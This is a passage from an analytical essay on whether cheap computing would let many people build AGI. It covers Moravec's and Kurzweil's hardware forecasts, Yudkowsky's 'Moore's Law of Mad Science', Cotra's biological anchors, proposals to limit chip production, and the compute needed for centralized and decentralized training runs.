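Several commenters said that Yudkowsky had misrepresented Moravec. Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec predicts AGI for about 2010, when supercomputers would match Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. Christiano traced this to the hardware forecast in *Mind Children* (1988), which gives 2010 as the date when a supercomputer would reach that level and 2030 for a personal computer. He read the forecast as predicting that AI would have major effects sometime between those dates. The writer Gwern Branwen added that Moravec, in his 1998 paper, treated hardware as a prerequisite that had to be met before research could properly begin. Yudkowsky answered that Moravec might have revised a failing forecast between 1988 and 1998.

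The commenters were closer to Moravec's published views, since he had not expected human-like machines until the necessary hardware cost $1,000. Yudkowsky also credits Moravec with nearly the right year for the supercomputer, which Yudkowsky dates to 2008, but it came several years earlier. Moravec reported in 2004 that several machines already exceeded 10^13 operations per second, including one that Virginia Tech had built from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million.

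Open Philanthropy defended such estimates by arguing that they can limit the date of AGI without pinpointing it. If an expensive method would probably work, AGI should arrive by the time somebody can afford that method, and sooner if somebody finds a cheaper one. Yudkowsky replied that nobody knew whether the expensive method would work. He suspected that scaling up the exact design of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to the size of a brain would stop bringing improvements at around the level one might expect of a GPT-4.

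Carl Shulman, who had co-written the Singularity Institute's 2010 paper, defended forecasts from hardware on different grounds. The computing power used by researchers had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human work going into AI had grown by only a few. He concluded that hardware explained more of the progress and deserved most of a forecaster's attention. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, objected that even a constant number of researchers keeps producing new algorithms. She asked whether any amount of extra computation would let Eliza, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, compete with GPT-3.

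Mark Xu, another commenter, offered a way to reconcile them. Each algorithm improves with more computation until the gains dwindle. A new algorithm may be only slightly better than the old one on a small computer but can keep improving on a large one. If researchers usually find such an algorithm soon after larger computers arrive, progress will follow hardware even though hardware alone doesn't produce it.

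Chess fits this description. Christiano compared Fritz, which won the 1995 World Computer Chess Championship, with Stockfish 8, a much later program:

- With the later program, somebody could have won in 1995 using about 50 times less computation.
- With later hardware, somebody could have won in 1995 while spending well over 1,000 times less on computation.
- With the old program, nobody could realistically have reached the level of play of 2015, however much computation they used.

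Hardware looks much more important in the first two comparisons, but software looks essential in the third. Asking what share of progress came from each is a bit like asking how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. Shulman pointed out that the newer chess programs work badly on old machines, which suggests that programmers designed them to exploit the hardware available at the time.

### What happened

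Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, has mostly borne out Moravec's expectation that AI improves with computing power. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. At the time, Cotra gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2052, while Yudkowsky had offered even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander concluded that the improvement since 2020 had come from computation, chiefly because companies had built giant data centres. He saw no change of method large enough to count as the paradigm shift Yudkowsky had expected.

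New ideas contributed almost as much as computation, however. Alexander cites Epoch AI figures showing that the computation used to train leading models grew 3.6 times a year. Better algorithms made each unit of computation about 3 times as effective each year. Together, these increased effective computation nearly 11 times a year, with computation accounting for about 54% of the growth on a logarithmic scale and algorithms for 46%. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would improve by only about 30% a year, and Alexander blames this for most of her error. Yudkowsky was therefore right that forecasters couldn't use hardware prices to predict how the computing power required would fall. But it fell through improvements within deep learning, whose overall rate people could measure, rather than through a method that made the old measurements useless.

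His guess about GPT has fared worse, since today's models are far more capable than GPT-4. That doesn't clearly refute it, because he was talking about the exact GPT design, which developers have since changed. Around 2024 they began training models to do much more computation before answering, and performance on long tasks started to improve faster. Alexander sees this as a bend in the trend rather than a new paradigm.

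Brain scanning contributed very little to this progress. Neural networks descend from a simple mathematical model of the neuron from the 1940s. Training uses calculus to adjust the network's numbers step by step and reduce its errors. Google researchers working on machine translation introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Neuroscience inspired some of the early ideas, but nobody had to work out how the cortex plans or understands speech. Builders used a method closer to the one Moravec had seen in the text readers of the 1990s, in which a program with many adjustable numbers learns what nobody knows how to write down.

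This also weakens Allen's criticism. Allen thought that software for human-level AI would require a deep scientific understanding of cognition, but companies have since built systems that write software and prove theorems without that understanding. Those systems aren't yet AGI by most accounts, so he could still be right about whatever they lack. He may well have been right, too, that understanding the brain gets harder as scientists go deeper, and neuroscientists are still far from the understanding Kurzweil expected.

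METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 3.5 minutes. By May 2026 METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is about as long as its current tasks can reliably measure. These are mostly software tasks with a clear measure of success, so the 16-hour figure doesn't mean that the model can do any job a person could finish in two working days.

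Kurzweil kept his prediction of 2029 in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. Many researchers once dismissed that date, but it now falls within the range that Astral Codex Ten gives for current expectations of AGI, from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The date could prove right even though he derived it from brain scanning and the price of computing, which fell more slowly than he expected.

Moravec's mechanism has held up better than Kurzweil's, but he was wrong about who would pay for the computation. He thought AI would have to wait for cheap machines, but the 49% annual growth in the price-performance of data-centre chips accounts for only around a third of the growth in training computation, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from companies buying more chips and running them for longer.

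## From cheap machines to many builders

The fifth link in the argument is that a cheap, fast computer would let many people build AGI. Even if $1,000 buys enough computing power, the number of builders depends on how much a builder has to know. Yudkowsky addressed this in the hardware section of his 2006 chapter on AI and global risk.

### Hardware in place of understanding

Yudkowsky began by disputing that large computers are what makes AI possible. He thought futurists outside the field talked about hardware because it is easy to measure, while progress in understanding intelligence is hard to graph. Forecasters like Moravec had asked how much hardware AI requires. Yudkowsky suggested asking how much researchers need to understand to build AI with the hardware they have. He argued that they need to understand less as hardware improves.

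Let *U*(*H*) be the least understanding needed to build AGI on hardware of power *H*. Yudkowsky claims that *U* falls as *H* rises. This is the same relationship as *R*(*K*), the computing power that builders with knowledge *K* need, read in the other direction. He used it in 2006 to argue that better hardware is dangerous, and in 2021 to argue that nobody could predict from hardware when AGI would arrive. The two arguments are compatible, because the understanding required can fall even if nobody knows how high it is.

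His extreme case was natural selection, which produced human intelligence with an enormous amount of computation and no understanding, by keeping the chance mutations that worked. This shows that computation can replace understanding completely, but it gives little idea of how much computation that takes. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years and whole populations of animals in which to test mutations. Someone would need to understand a good deal to produce intelligence with only a desktop computer.

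Yudkowsky saw no obvious reason why more computing power would also make it easier to build Friendly AI, his term for AI whose builders have given it goals that are good for people. With enough computing power, a builder can combine techniques that work without knowing why they work. But he thought that giving an AI particular goals, and keeping them stable while it improved itself, would require understanding, however fast the computer was.

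If safe AI requires a fixed level of understanding *S*, then anyone whose understanding falls between *U*(*H*), the level needed to build AGI on hardware *H*, and *S* can build AGI but can't make it safe. For example, if *S* is 90 on an invented scale of 0 to 100 and today's hardware puts *U* at 80, the dangerous builders are those between 80 and 90. Better hardware that lowers *U* to 50 widens that range to between 50 and 90. Yudkowsky thought the world could survive if people failed at both AI and Friendly AI, or succeeded at both, but not if they succeeded at AI and failed at Friendly AI, which was the outcome Moore's law made easier.

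*S* may not stay fixed. Developers now use a lot of computing power to train models to behave as intended and to test whether they do. Both would be harder on slow machines. But a builder who doesn't understand a system may not know what to test it for, so this doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky.

Near the end of the chapter he described another way for AI to become easier to build without becoming safer. Researchers had spent decades improving techniques such as neural networks, which reach decisions in ways their users can't trace. He feared that people would eventually be able to combine powerful published techniques into an unsafe AI, while building a safe one would mean redoing thirty years of work. Published techniques are free to copy, so this worry doesn't depend on the price of hardware.

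### How many builders follow

The trade-off between hardware and understanding doesn't by itself mean there will be many builders. Yudkowsky wrote that Moore's law makes it easier to build unsafe AI, but fortunately not easy. He doubted that AI would be easy to build even when somebody finally built it, because some groups would be making enormous efforts and one of them would probably succeed as soon as an enormous effort was enough.

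This is a good argument against the idea that a lone amateur will build the first AGI. As the understanding required to build AGI falls, the people with the most talent and money reach the required level first. Elsewhere in the chapter, Yudkowsky imagined the makers of a promising prototype raising $100 million in venture capital and using it to buy a thousand times more computing power. He doubted that this would make the prototype a thousand times more intelligent, but he didn't want to rely on that doubt. Human brains are only about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, which suggested to him that a modest increase in hardware could support a large improvement in software. A start-up with $100 million is smaller than a state, but it can buy far more computing power than a desktop computer provides.

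Amateurs could follow once hardware had improved further and the first builders' methods had spread. By then, the first AGI might already have determined the outcome, which Yudkowsky called a first-mover effect. This effect requires that the first AI to pass some critical level of ability could wipe out humanity if unsafe, and could prevent later AIs from doing so if safe. Somebody would then have to solve the safety problem only once, but before anyone else built an AI to a lower safety standard.

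If he was right about this, cheap hardware is dangerous mainly because it leaves careful builders less time. How soon the first careless group can build AGI then matters more than how many people eventually could. The fifth link matters more if AI improves slowly, because many people could then have AGI for a long time without any of their systems being able to stop the others.

Yudkowsky described one way many people could get enormously powerful computers before anyone had built AGI. He imagined a well-meaning international consortium that develops molecular nanotechnology and prevents its physical dangers, such as machines that copy themselves out of control. Computers built with the technology still spread, either because nobody restricts them or because people get around the restrictions. Somebody then uses one to build an unsafe AI by brute force. He found this especially worrying because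 such computers would be among the first and easiest uses of nanotechnology, and would seem among the safest. But the scenario depends on a sudden jump in hardware, and nobody has built a computer of this kind.

### Moore's Law of Mad Science

The best-known version of this worry comes from a later section of the chapter, on how AI interacts with other technologies. Yudkowsky says there that he counts any technology that increases computing power as a net negative, because it lowers the theoretical sophistication needed to build AI but doesn't help to make it friendly. He sums this up with a joke, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", which says that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls one point every eighteen months.

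The earliest dated wording appears to be in Yudkowsky's draft of 31 August 2006. It could be a few months older, because Yudkowsky (2006) had already sent an earlier draft to several mailing lists on 4 June, in the email *Two draft papers*. Futurist Speaker places the remark nearly twenty years after 1996, about nine years too late. It also calls the remark Moore's Law *for* Mad Science, a version also in circulation.

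The joke makes several claims that the hardware section doesn't. It refers to IQ, a score for one person's general ability, while the hardware section is about how much researchers understand, which they can improve by reading each other's papers without anyone's IQ changing. The joke is also about destroying the world by any means, while the hardware section is about building AI. Finally, the joke gives a rate, but the chapter contains no measurement of how fast the required understanding falls.

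Yudkowsky evidently took the eighteen-month interval from the popular version of Moore's law. Nobody can measure the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world, since no one has done it. There is also no reason to think that it would drop by one point every eighteen months. A new technology might lower the requirement by thirty points in a year, and a new safeguard might raise it.

Taken literally, the joke implies that a slow drop in the required IQ would rapidly increase the number of people who have it. Test designers scale IQ so that the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. If destroying the world took an IQ of 160 in 2006, about one person in 32,000 scored high enough. After twenty years of falling one point every eighteen months, the requirement would be about 147, which about one person in 1,100 reaches. The share of people who could do it would have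 grown about thirtyfold, even though the requirement would still be far above average. IQ tests can't reliably measure scores this high, so the calculation only illustrates why a small, steady drop would be worrying.

Readers of the blog Schneier on Security (2015) raised some of these problems. One argued that resourcefulness matters more than IQ, saying they could probably learn how to build a nuclear bomb from the internet without a strong grasp of the physics, but couldn't get the materials. Another joked that in about thirty more years a dog would be smart enough. The joke illustrates how little sense it makes to extend the trend indefinitely, although at the stated rate thirty years would lower the required IQ by only twenty points.

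The objection about materials is the more serious one, because the joke leaves out requirements other than intelligence. Someone who wants to do enormous damage needs knowledge, practical skill, materials and money, and a technology can make one of these easier to get without making the others easier. Bostrom has since asked what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear weapon at home from common materials. That would be a disaster at any level of IQ, and physics rules it out however clever people are.

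Biology is one of the few fields where researchers have tested whether new technology lets unskilled people do difficult work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a laboratory. About 5.2% of those who could use AI models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers estimated that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, though the data were consistent with anything from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling.

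This is some evidence against a steady fall in the skill required, at least for laboratory work, where most of the novices failed despite having plenty of information. The evidence isn't strong, because only about nine people completed the sequence, so the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. The trial also used models from mid-2025 and compared AI with the internet, which may itself have lowered the skill required. The results don't transfer easily to building AGI, which doesn't require this kind of laboratory work.

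### The case against regulating computers

The last step in the argument is that nobody could prevent all these people from building AGI. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't rely on legal limits on supercomputers to keep anyone from ever developing AI, because laptops eventually become as powerful as earlier supercomputers.

Price trends support his view. When IBM's Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing speed in 2005, it ran at 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second and was one of the fastest computers in the world. At January 2020 prices, graphics cards with the same peak speed cost about $8,000. A law that covered only machines at least as fast as Blue Gene/L would therefore have covered some hobbyists' computers fifteen years later. If lawmakers instead kept raising the limit so that it covered only the largest machines, everyone else could legally own more computing power each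 year.

But the laptop argument only shows that such limits can't work forever. If a supercomputer is ten thousand times as fast as a laptop, and laptop speeds double every two years, laptops will take almost 27 years to catch up. A law that kept AI researchers off supercomputers could have delayed AI by decades if AI needed that much computing power. Yudkowsky was asking whether regulation could prevent AI permanently, which is much harder than delaying it.

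He also gave political reasons. The usual objection to such proposals is that if supercomputers are outlawed, only outlaws will have them, so proponents must show that having fewer such machines is worth having them in worse hands. He thought the benefits of a limit were uncertain and expected the whole AI community to fight it desperately, and he wouldn't argue for one. But if a proposal somehow came close to becoming law, he wouldn't put much effort into opposing it. He didn't expect researchers working on Friendly AI to need the supercomputers of their day, since brute force wouldn't solve their problem.

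A comparison with nuclear weapons was central to his pessimism. Governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling plutonium and enriched uranium, but the raw materials for AI were already in people's watches, phones and dishwashers. Building dangerous AI required knowledge that people did not yet have, rather than large, visible installations such as the centrifuges that enrich uranium. He asked readers to imagine that lumps of enriched uranium had been powering cars and ships worldwide before the physicist Leo Szilard first thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

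Yudkowsky sorted plans for reducing the risk from AI by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails catastrophically if even one person or small group refuses. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large group, such as a country's voters or the members of the United Nations, and usually takes decades of campaigning. A local strategy needs only one team with enough talent and money. He thought that slowing down a dangerous technology takes a majoritarian strategy, which is difficult but sometimes possible, and that halting one tends to take a unanimous strategy, which is impossible. He therefore preferred the local strategy of making sure that the first AI was friendly, though he thought this would be extremely difficult.

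Cheap computers alone don't make unanimity necessary. People can easily get many dangerous things, and societies cope because one person can do only limited damage with them. Yudkowsky wrote that a majoritarian strategy could work if no single unsafe AI could cause a global catastrophe, for example because more numerous friendly AIs could protect people from it. No law could change whether a single AI would be capable of causing such a catastrophe. The sixth link therefore depends on how powerful a single AGI would be, as well as on how many people could build one.

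### Berglas's plan to stop making fast chips

In *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, Anthony Berglas (2008) accepted most of the argument but still thought control was possible. He agreed that preventing people from writing intelligent programs would be like trying to stop the spread of knowledge, and that once researchers got close, a small team of clever programmers anywhere in the world could finish the work.

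He based this partly on the size of the human genome, which would fit on an audio CD. He estimated that the genetic differences that make humans more intelligent than chimpanzees might amount to only 0.01 megabytes, so he thought a few clever insights might solve the problem of AI quite suddenly. But a short solution can still take a very long time to find, an objection that also applies to Kurzweil's argument from the genome.

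Berglas estimated the hardware by applying Moravec's method to a different part of the brain. Desktop computers could understand speech almost as well as people, and he judged that people use well over 0.01% of the brain's volume for this. A computer ten thousand times as fast as a desktop would therefore probably match the whole brain. In 2008, Moravec found the same gap between an ordinary PC and the brain.

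A small team could write the program but couldn't make the chips, because chip-making takes large investments, extremely pure silicon, complex machinery and specialists in many fields. Berglas proposed making it illegal to produce faster computers, so that an AI would be short of computing power however good its program was.

Berglas also took nuclear weapons as his precedent, but drew the opposite conclusion to Yudkowsky's. Building a bomb is relatively easy for anyone who has enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but making those materials is much harder, and he thought this was why people were still alive. Using a similar image, he argued that if somebody invented a safe, affordable car that ran on plutonium, people would refuse to let it onto the roads because they would know how dangerous it was to spread plutonium throughout society. He hoped they could come to see computers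 the same way.

The two differ partly in timing. Yudkowsky's uranium cars are already on the roads when Szilard has his idea, while people can still decide against Berglas's plutonium car. Berglas admitted that computers were closer to Yudkowsky's case, because existing machines might already be powerful enough for AI, especially if somebody combined them into a supercomputer or a botnet, a network of other people's computers that a criminal secretly controls. Ideally, he wrote, governments would make new processors slower and destroy the existing ones. He thought people could manage with the desktop computers of 1990, which were a thousand times weaker but could run nearly every useful application except graphically elaborate games.

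This policy would be far more drastic than a ban on faster chips, and it brings back much of the difficulty that Yudkowsky described. Hundreds of millions of owners would have to give up working machines. Complete compliance wouldn't be necessary, since by Berglas's figures a builder would need ten thousand ordinary desktops to match one brain, but a botnet could supply that many.

Berglas expected limits on hardware to delay disaster by "a few decades or centuries". The delay could be much shorter, because better algorithms reduce the computing power a builder needs. Epoch AI measured a recent improvement in algorithms of about threefold a year, a rate that would make up for a thousandfold loss of hardware in a little over six years. Progress would probably be slower under a ban, since researchers found many of these improvements by running experiments on ever larger computers. Berglas didn't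 discuss how much the ban would slow research into algorithms, though his estimate depends on it.

He called Yudkowsky's alternative, Friendly AI, "probably just wishful thinking", because he expected competition between AIs to favour whichever was best at taking over the world. But he pointed out that limits on hardware wouldn't stop anyone from researching Friendly AI and would give researchers more time. Yudkowsky had no obvious reason to disagree, since he didn't expect that research to need powerful computers.

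### Branwen on chip factories

Gwern Branwen's *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012) cites Berglas's proposal and asks whether anyone could carry it out. Branwen was mainly interested in delaying whole brain emulation, which some people consider dangerous and which needs enormous computing power. He said he couldn't make the case that anybody *should* slow down computing, because slower economic growth also causes deaths, so he assumed for the sake of argument that somebody had made it.

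Computers are everywhere, but very few factories can make their chips. Fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing, and newer generations of chips, which have smaller components, had fewer makers. Branwen reproduces a 2012 chart that lists 20 manufacturers of older 130-nanometre chips and only five of the newest, at 20 to 22 nanometres. He compares the industry to a bow tie, in which many materials and skills go in at one side, countless products come out at the other, and everything passes through the factories in the knot.

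The factories are also expensive. Branwen puts the cost of a new one at about $1.5 billion in 1998, $2 billion in 2004, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC later planned one for $26 billion, about as much as the Manhattan Project cost in 2012 dollars. Some people in the industry expected the price to double every three or four years, but the figures from 1998 to 2010 imply that it doubled only about every seven. Even at that rate, chip factories were becoming less affordable for small actors while chips got cheaper.

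This answers part of Yudkowsky's comparison with uranium. He had said that building dangerous AI would require no large, visible installations, but modern chip factories are both large and visible. One Intel factory has 400,000 square feet of cleanrooms. To build another, the company used the world's largest land-based crane, which arrived in about 250 truckloads. Branwen thought that governments could regulate these factories or shut them down, but that terrorists and other small groups couldn't stop the industry.

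Branwen argues that regulation would slow computing even if it drove chip-making into many small, hidden factories. He says the industry is concentrated because manufacturing on a large scale is so much cheaper, and manufacturers improve a product and cut its cost as they make more of it. He gives the example of one of the first modern computers, whose builders found that ordinary mass-produced vacuum tubes were often more reliable than expensive ones sold for their long life. Small factories would lose these advantages, so their chips would cost more and improve more slowly.

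Moore's law had survived for more than fifty years, but Branwen pointed out that nobody had seriously tried to stop it. Governments had subsidised chip research, and the main chip-making countries had been at peace. States have abandoned useful technologies before. Ming China gave up its great sea voyages, and Tokugawa Japan suppressed firearms.

Branwen argues convincingly that states could slow the second link in the argument, the falling price of computing. Yudkowsky's remark about laptops assumes this link, because laptops will match today's supercomputers only if chip factories keep improving. A few governments could interrupt that improvement without the agreement of every computer owner, as long as they included the governments of the countries with the factories. This is a majoritarian strategy under Yudkowsky's classification.

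It is less clear how much slowing down chips would delay AGI. Branwen expected brain emulation to depend mostly on hardware and other routes to AGI to depend more on algorithms, so it would probably delay emulation more than the other routes. People would also keep the computers they already owned, so such a plan would have to start before ordinary machines were powerful enough for AGI.

Uranium is also easier to control because it has few uses apart from bombs and electricity, while almost every business needs computers. Berglas's plan would have burdened all of these businesses because of the danger posed by a few. Current proposals try to avoid this by covering only specialised AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that these are very different from the chips in phones and laptops.

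## The cost of training, which the forecasts left out

The brain estimates in the first link cover only the compute needed to run a brain-equivalent system. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, an online preview of *Robot*, Moravec (1998) rated people and animals by the "smallest general-purpose computer needed to mimic their behavior". This measure leaves out the decades an adult human has spent learning, as does Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 calculations per second.

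Moravec and Kurzweil both knew that a machine would have to learn, but neither included the cost of that learning in the $1,000. In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec wrote that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge" as well as speed. He proposed building up that knowledge by evolving robots in several stages, roughly as the brain had evolved. Kurzweil had spent years training a computer to recognise speech, and he often pointed out that every later computer could load the result.

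A small actor who wants to build AGI has to pay the full cost of training, which someone who buys a trained robot can ignore.

### A human lifetime of computing

The simplest estimate treats growing up as a training run. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, and Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP/s was probably enough to match the brain, so:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

With Moravec's figure for the brain the total is 10^23, and with Kurzweil's it is 10^25.

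A computer that matches the brain and learns as efficiently as a child would need thirty years of training to reach an adult's abilities. To finish in 100 days, it would have to be more than a hundred times as fast. Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots on factory computers that, by his figures, would perform 10^17 operations per second and could complete 10^24 in just under four months. His account of how robots would learn was sensible, but it put the training far beyond a $1,000 budget.

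### Cotra's biological anchors

Nobody knows whether a machine can learn as efficiently as a child. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), which Yudkowsky later criticised, estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI" with the methods of 2020, comparing the lifetime figure with several alternatives. "Transformative" meant, roughly, able to raise the growth of the world economy from about 3% a year to about 30%. Epoch AI explains that Cotra's approach treats the brain as a proof of concept, since whatever computation "trained" it was enough to train a general intelligence. It is hard, however, to decide what counts as the brain's training.

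Cotra gave the lifetime figure only a 5% chance of being the right guide. Machines in 2020 needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which a person would need about a hundred lifetimes to read. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, trained on ten thousand lifetimes of experience. Babies may also start out with knowledge that evolution supplied, such as what faces look like. To allow for this, she raised the middle of the estimate a thousandfold, to 10^27 FLOP.

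Even that seemed too low to her. AlphaStar had used about 10^23 FLOP at a cost of around $1 million, and she reasoned that if ten or a thousand times as much computation were enough for transformative AI, some rich company should already have paid for that much.

At the other extreme, builders might have to repeat the work of evolution. Cotra counted about 10^16 seconds since the first neurons appeared. For a typical moment in that period she assumed 10^21 animals about as simple as nematode worms, each performing 10^4 FLOP/s. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10^41 FLOP. (Leaving out the larger animals makes surprisingly little difference. Seven billion human brains at 10^15 FLOP/s come to 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, which is less than the worms' 10^25.)

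Most of her weight went to three estimates that start from neural networks. They use the formula

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *D*

*F* is the computation the model does for each second of human thought. *H* is the horizon, the number of such seconds the model has to run before it can learn whether it did well. *D* is the number of examples it needs, which grows with the size of the model. Cotra set *F* at about 10^16, ten times her figure for the brain, which implied a model with about 3 × 10^14 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

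If we assume for simplicity that each parameter needs one example, training takes 3 × 10^30 FLOP with a horizon of one second, about 3 × 10^35 with a horizon of one day, and about 10^38 with a horizon of one year. Cotra's rule for *D* was a little more complicated, but her results cover nearly the same range. The horizon matters so much because a model learning to chat gets feedback on every word, while a model learning to run a research project might go months without feedback on whether its plan worked.

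For her remaining anchor, she sets the number of parameters equal to the size of the human genome in bytes, about 750 million, and assumes horizons of one to 32 years. The table's figure for this anchor is again based on one example per parameter.

| What training resembles | Training compute, FLOP | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^24, adjusted to 10^27 | 5% |
| A neural network with a horizon of seconds or minutes | About 10^31 | 20% |
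| A model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | About 10^33 | 10% |
| A neural network with a horizon of hours or days | Between 10^31 and 10^38 | 30% |
| A neural network with a horizon of months or years | About 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than evolution | Not estimated | 10% |

A desktop computer running at 10^14 FLOP/s would take about three billion years to perform 10^31 FLOP. Cotra instead expected companies to spend more, chips to get cheaper and algorithms to improve until the training became affordable, which gave her the median date of 2052.

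According to Astral Codex Ten, that date now looks about twenty years too late. By 2022, Cotra had moved her own median to around 2040. She had forecast spending and chip prices well but badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. Her main source for that rate was a study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or by half every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, and said she had spent less time on this number than on any other part of her model. But researchers had already made most of the easy improvements in image recognition, while frontier models had much more room to improve.

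Cotra and Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, assumed that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, or about 600-fold in five years. At the measured rate of 10.7-fold a year, it grows about 140,000-fold in five years. When John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's version, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra's strange collection of anchors distorted her forecast less than critics expected, because the highest and lowest nearly cancel out. According to Astral Codex Ten, keeping only the anchor with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the result. Cotra, who now works at METR, was still underestimating progress in 2026. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the software engineering forecasts she made on 14 January felt "much too conservative" a month later.

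### What real training runs use

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It puts Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest training run it knows of. The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. (The 3.6-fold growth in the comparison with Cotra also draws on projections.) If the fivefold trend has continued, the largest runs of late 2026 use between 3 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

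Developers seldom publish how much compute they used to train a model. When Epoch AI can't calculate a model's training compute directly, it sometimes estimates it from the model's benchmark scores, so individual figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. An error of that size hardly matters when comparing training compute with what a desktop can provide.

Training Grok 4 took as much computation as 500 human lifetimes at Carlsmith's rate. By most accounts the model isn't AGI, so the plain lifetime figure was too low, at least for today's methods. Cotra's adjusted figure of 10^27 FLOP has held up better, though algorithms have improved so much since 2020 that matching a modern training run with 2020 algorithms would take far more FLOP.

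A good graphics card can give a desktop 10^14 FLOP/s, which is Moravec's figure for the brain. Training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That desktop would need 2 × 10^11 seconds, or about 6,000 years, to do the same amount of computation, even if it ran nonstop at full speed.

| Training run | FLOP | One desktop | Moravec's factory computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^24 | 320 years | 4 months |
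| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 6,300 years | 6 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 158,000 years | 160 years |

Real training rarely runs at more than about a third of a chip's peak speed, so the actual times would be roughly three times as long.

Nobody would start a 6,300-year run, because a computer bought later would finish first. If desktop speed doubles every 2.46 years, as graphics card performance per dollar did between 2006 and 2021, the owner would finish soonest by waiting about 27 years, buying a computer about 1,800 times as fast, and training for three and a half years. For Grok 4, the wait would be 38 years. The same reasoning limits how much companies can gain from longer runs. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, but runs may soon stop getting longer, because beyond some length it is better to start later with better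 chips and methods.

Yudkowsky was right that laptops eventually catch up with any fixed amount of computation. But when desktops became fast enough to run a mind, desktops that could train one would still be decades away, unless algorithms greatly reduced the computation needed. Meanwhile, the companies with the largest computers would also be making progress.

### Why scattered desktops don't make a cluster

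Using 6,300 desktops instead of one would not cut the training time from 6,300 years to one year. Together they would have the arithmetic speed, but each would have too little memory, and they couldn't exchange data fast enough.

Training a model takes more memory than running it. The usual methods keep around 16 bytes for every parameter, to hold the parameter, the latest correction to it and running averages of earlier corrections. A graphics card with 32 gigabytes can therefore train a model of about two billion parameters. A 72-billion-parameter model, which is small by the standards of 2026, takes more than a terabyte. Builders can split a model between machines, but the machines must then constantly exchange intermediate results.

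Communication is slow even when every machine can hold the whole model. In the standard method, each machine works on different examples, and after every batch they all average their corrections to the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long this would take for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, over home connections that upload 60 million bits a second. Each exchange of corrections would take eight days. Training needs about 235,000 exchanges, so the communication alone would take 5,000 years. Chips inside one server exchange data tens of thousands of times faster than these home connections.

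Researchers have found ways to train models with much less communication. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how strangers trained a language model of 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. Each participant trained alone for 30 steps before sharing anything. It then divided its corrections into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block, using 2 bits for the size of each one and 12 bits for its position. This took 896 bits per block, while sending the full block would have taken 131,072, about 146 times as many. Each participant kept a record of what it hadn't sent and added it to later rounds, so that small corrections weren't permanently lost.

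Anyone could join, so some participants might cheat. A validator tested a sample of the submitted corrections on small amounts of data to see whether they improved the model. It also checked that each correction helped more on the data assigned to the participant who submitted it than on other data, which caught people who copied someone else's work.

The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained in the normal way. It did somewhat worse than LLaMA-2-70B on several tests of common sense. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't tightly controlled, because the models learned from different data. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased to use such a model in 2023 or 2024.

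The result is impressive, but the training did not run on desktops. Each participant needed a server with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, which costs several hundred thousand dollars, and Clark counted only about 20 participants. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training on 1.1 trillion tokens took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a fortieth of the compute used to train GPT-4 and a thousandth of that used to train Grok 4.

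| Run over the internet | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved participants |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
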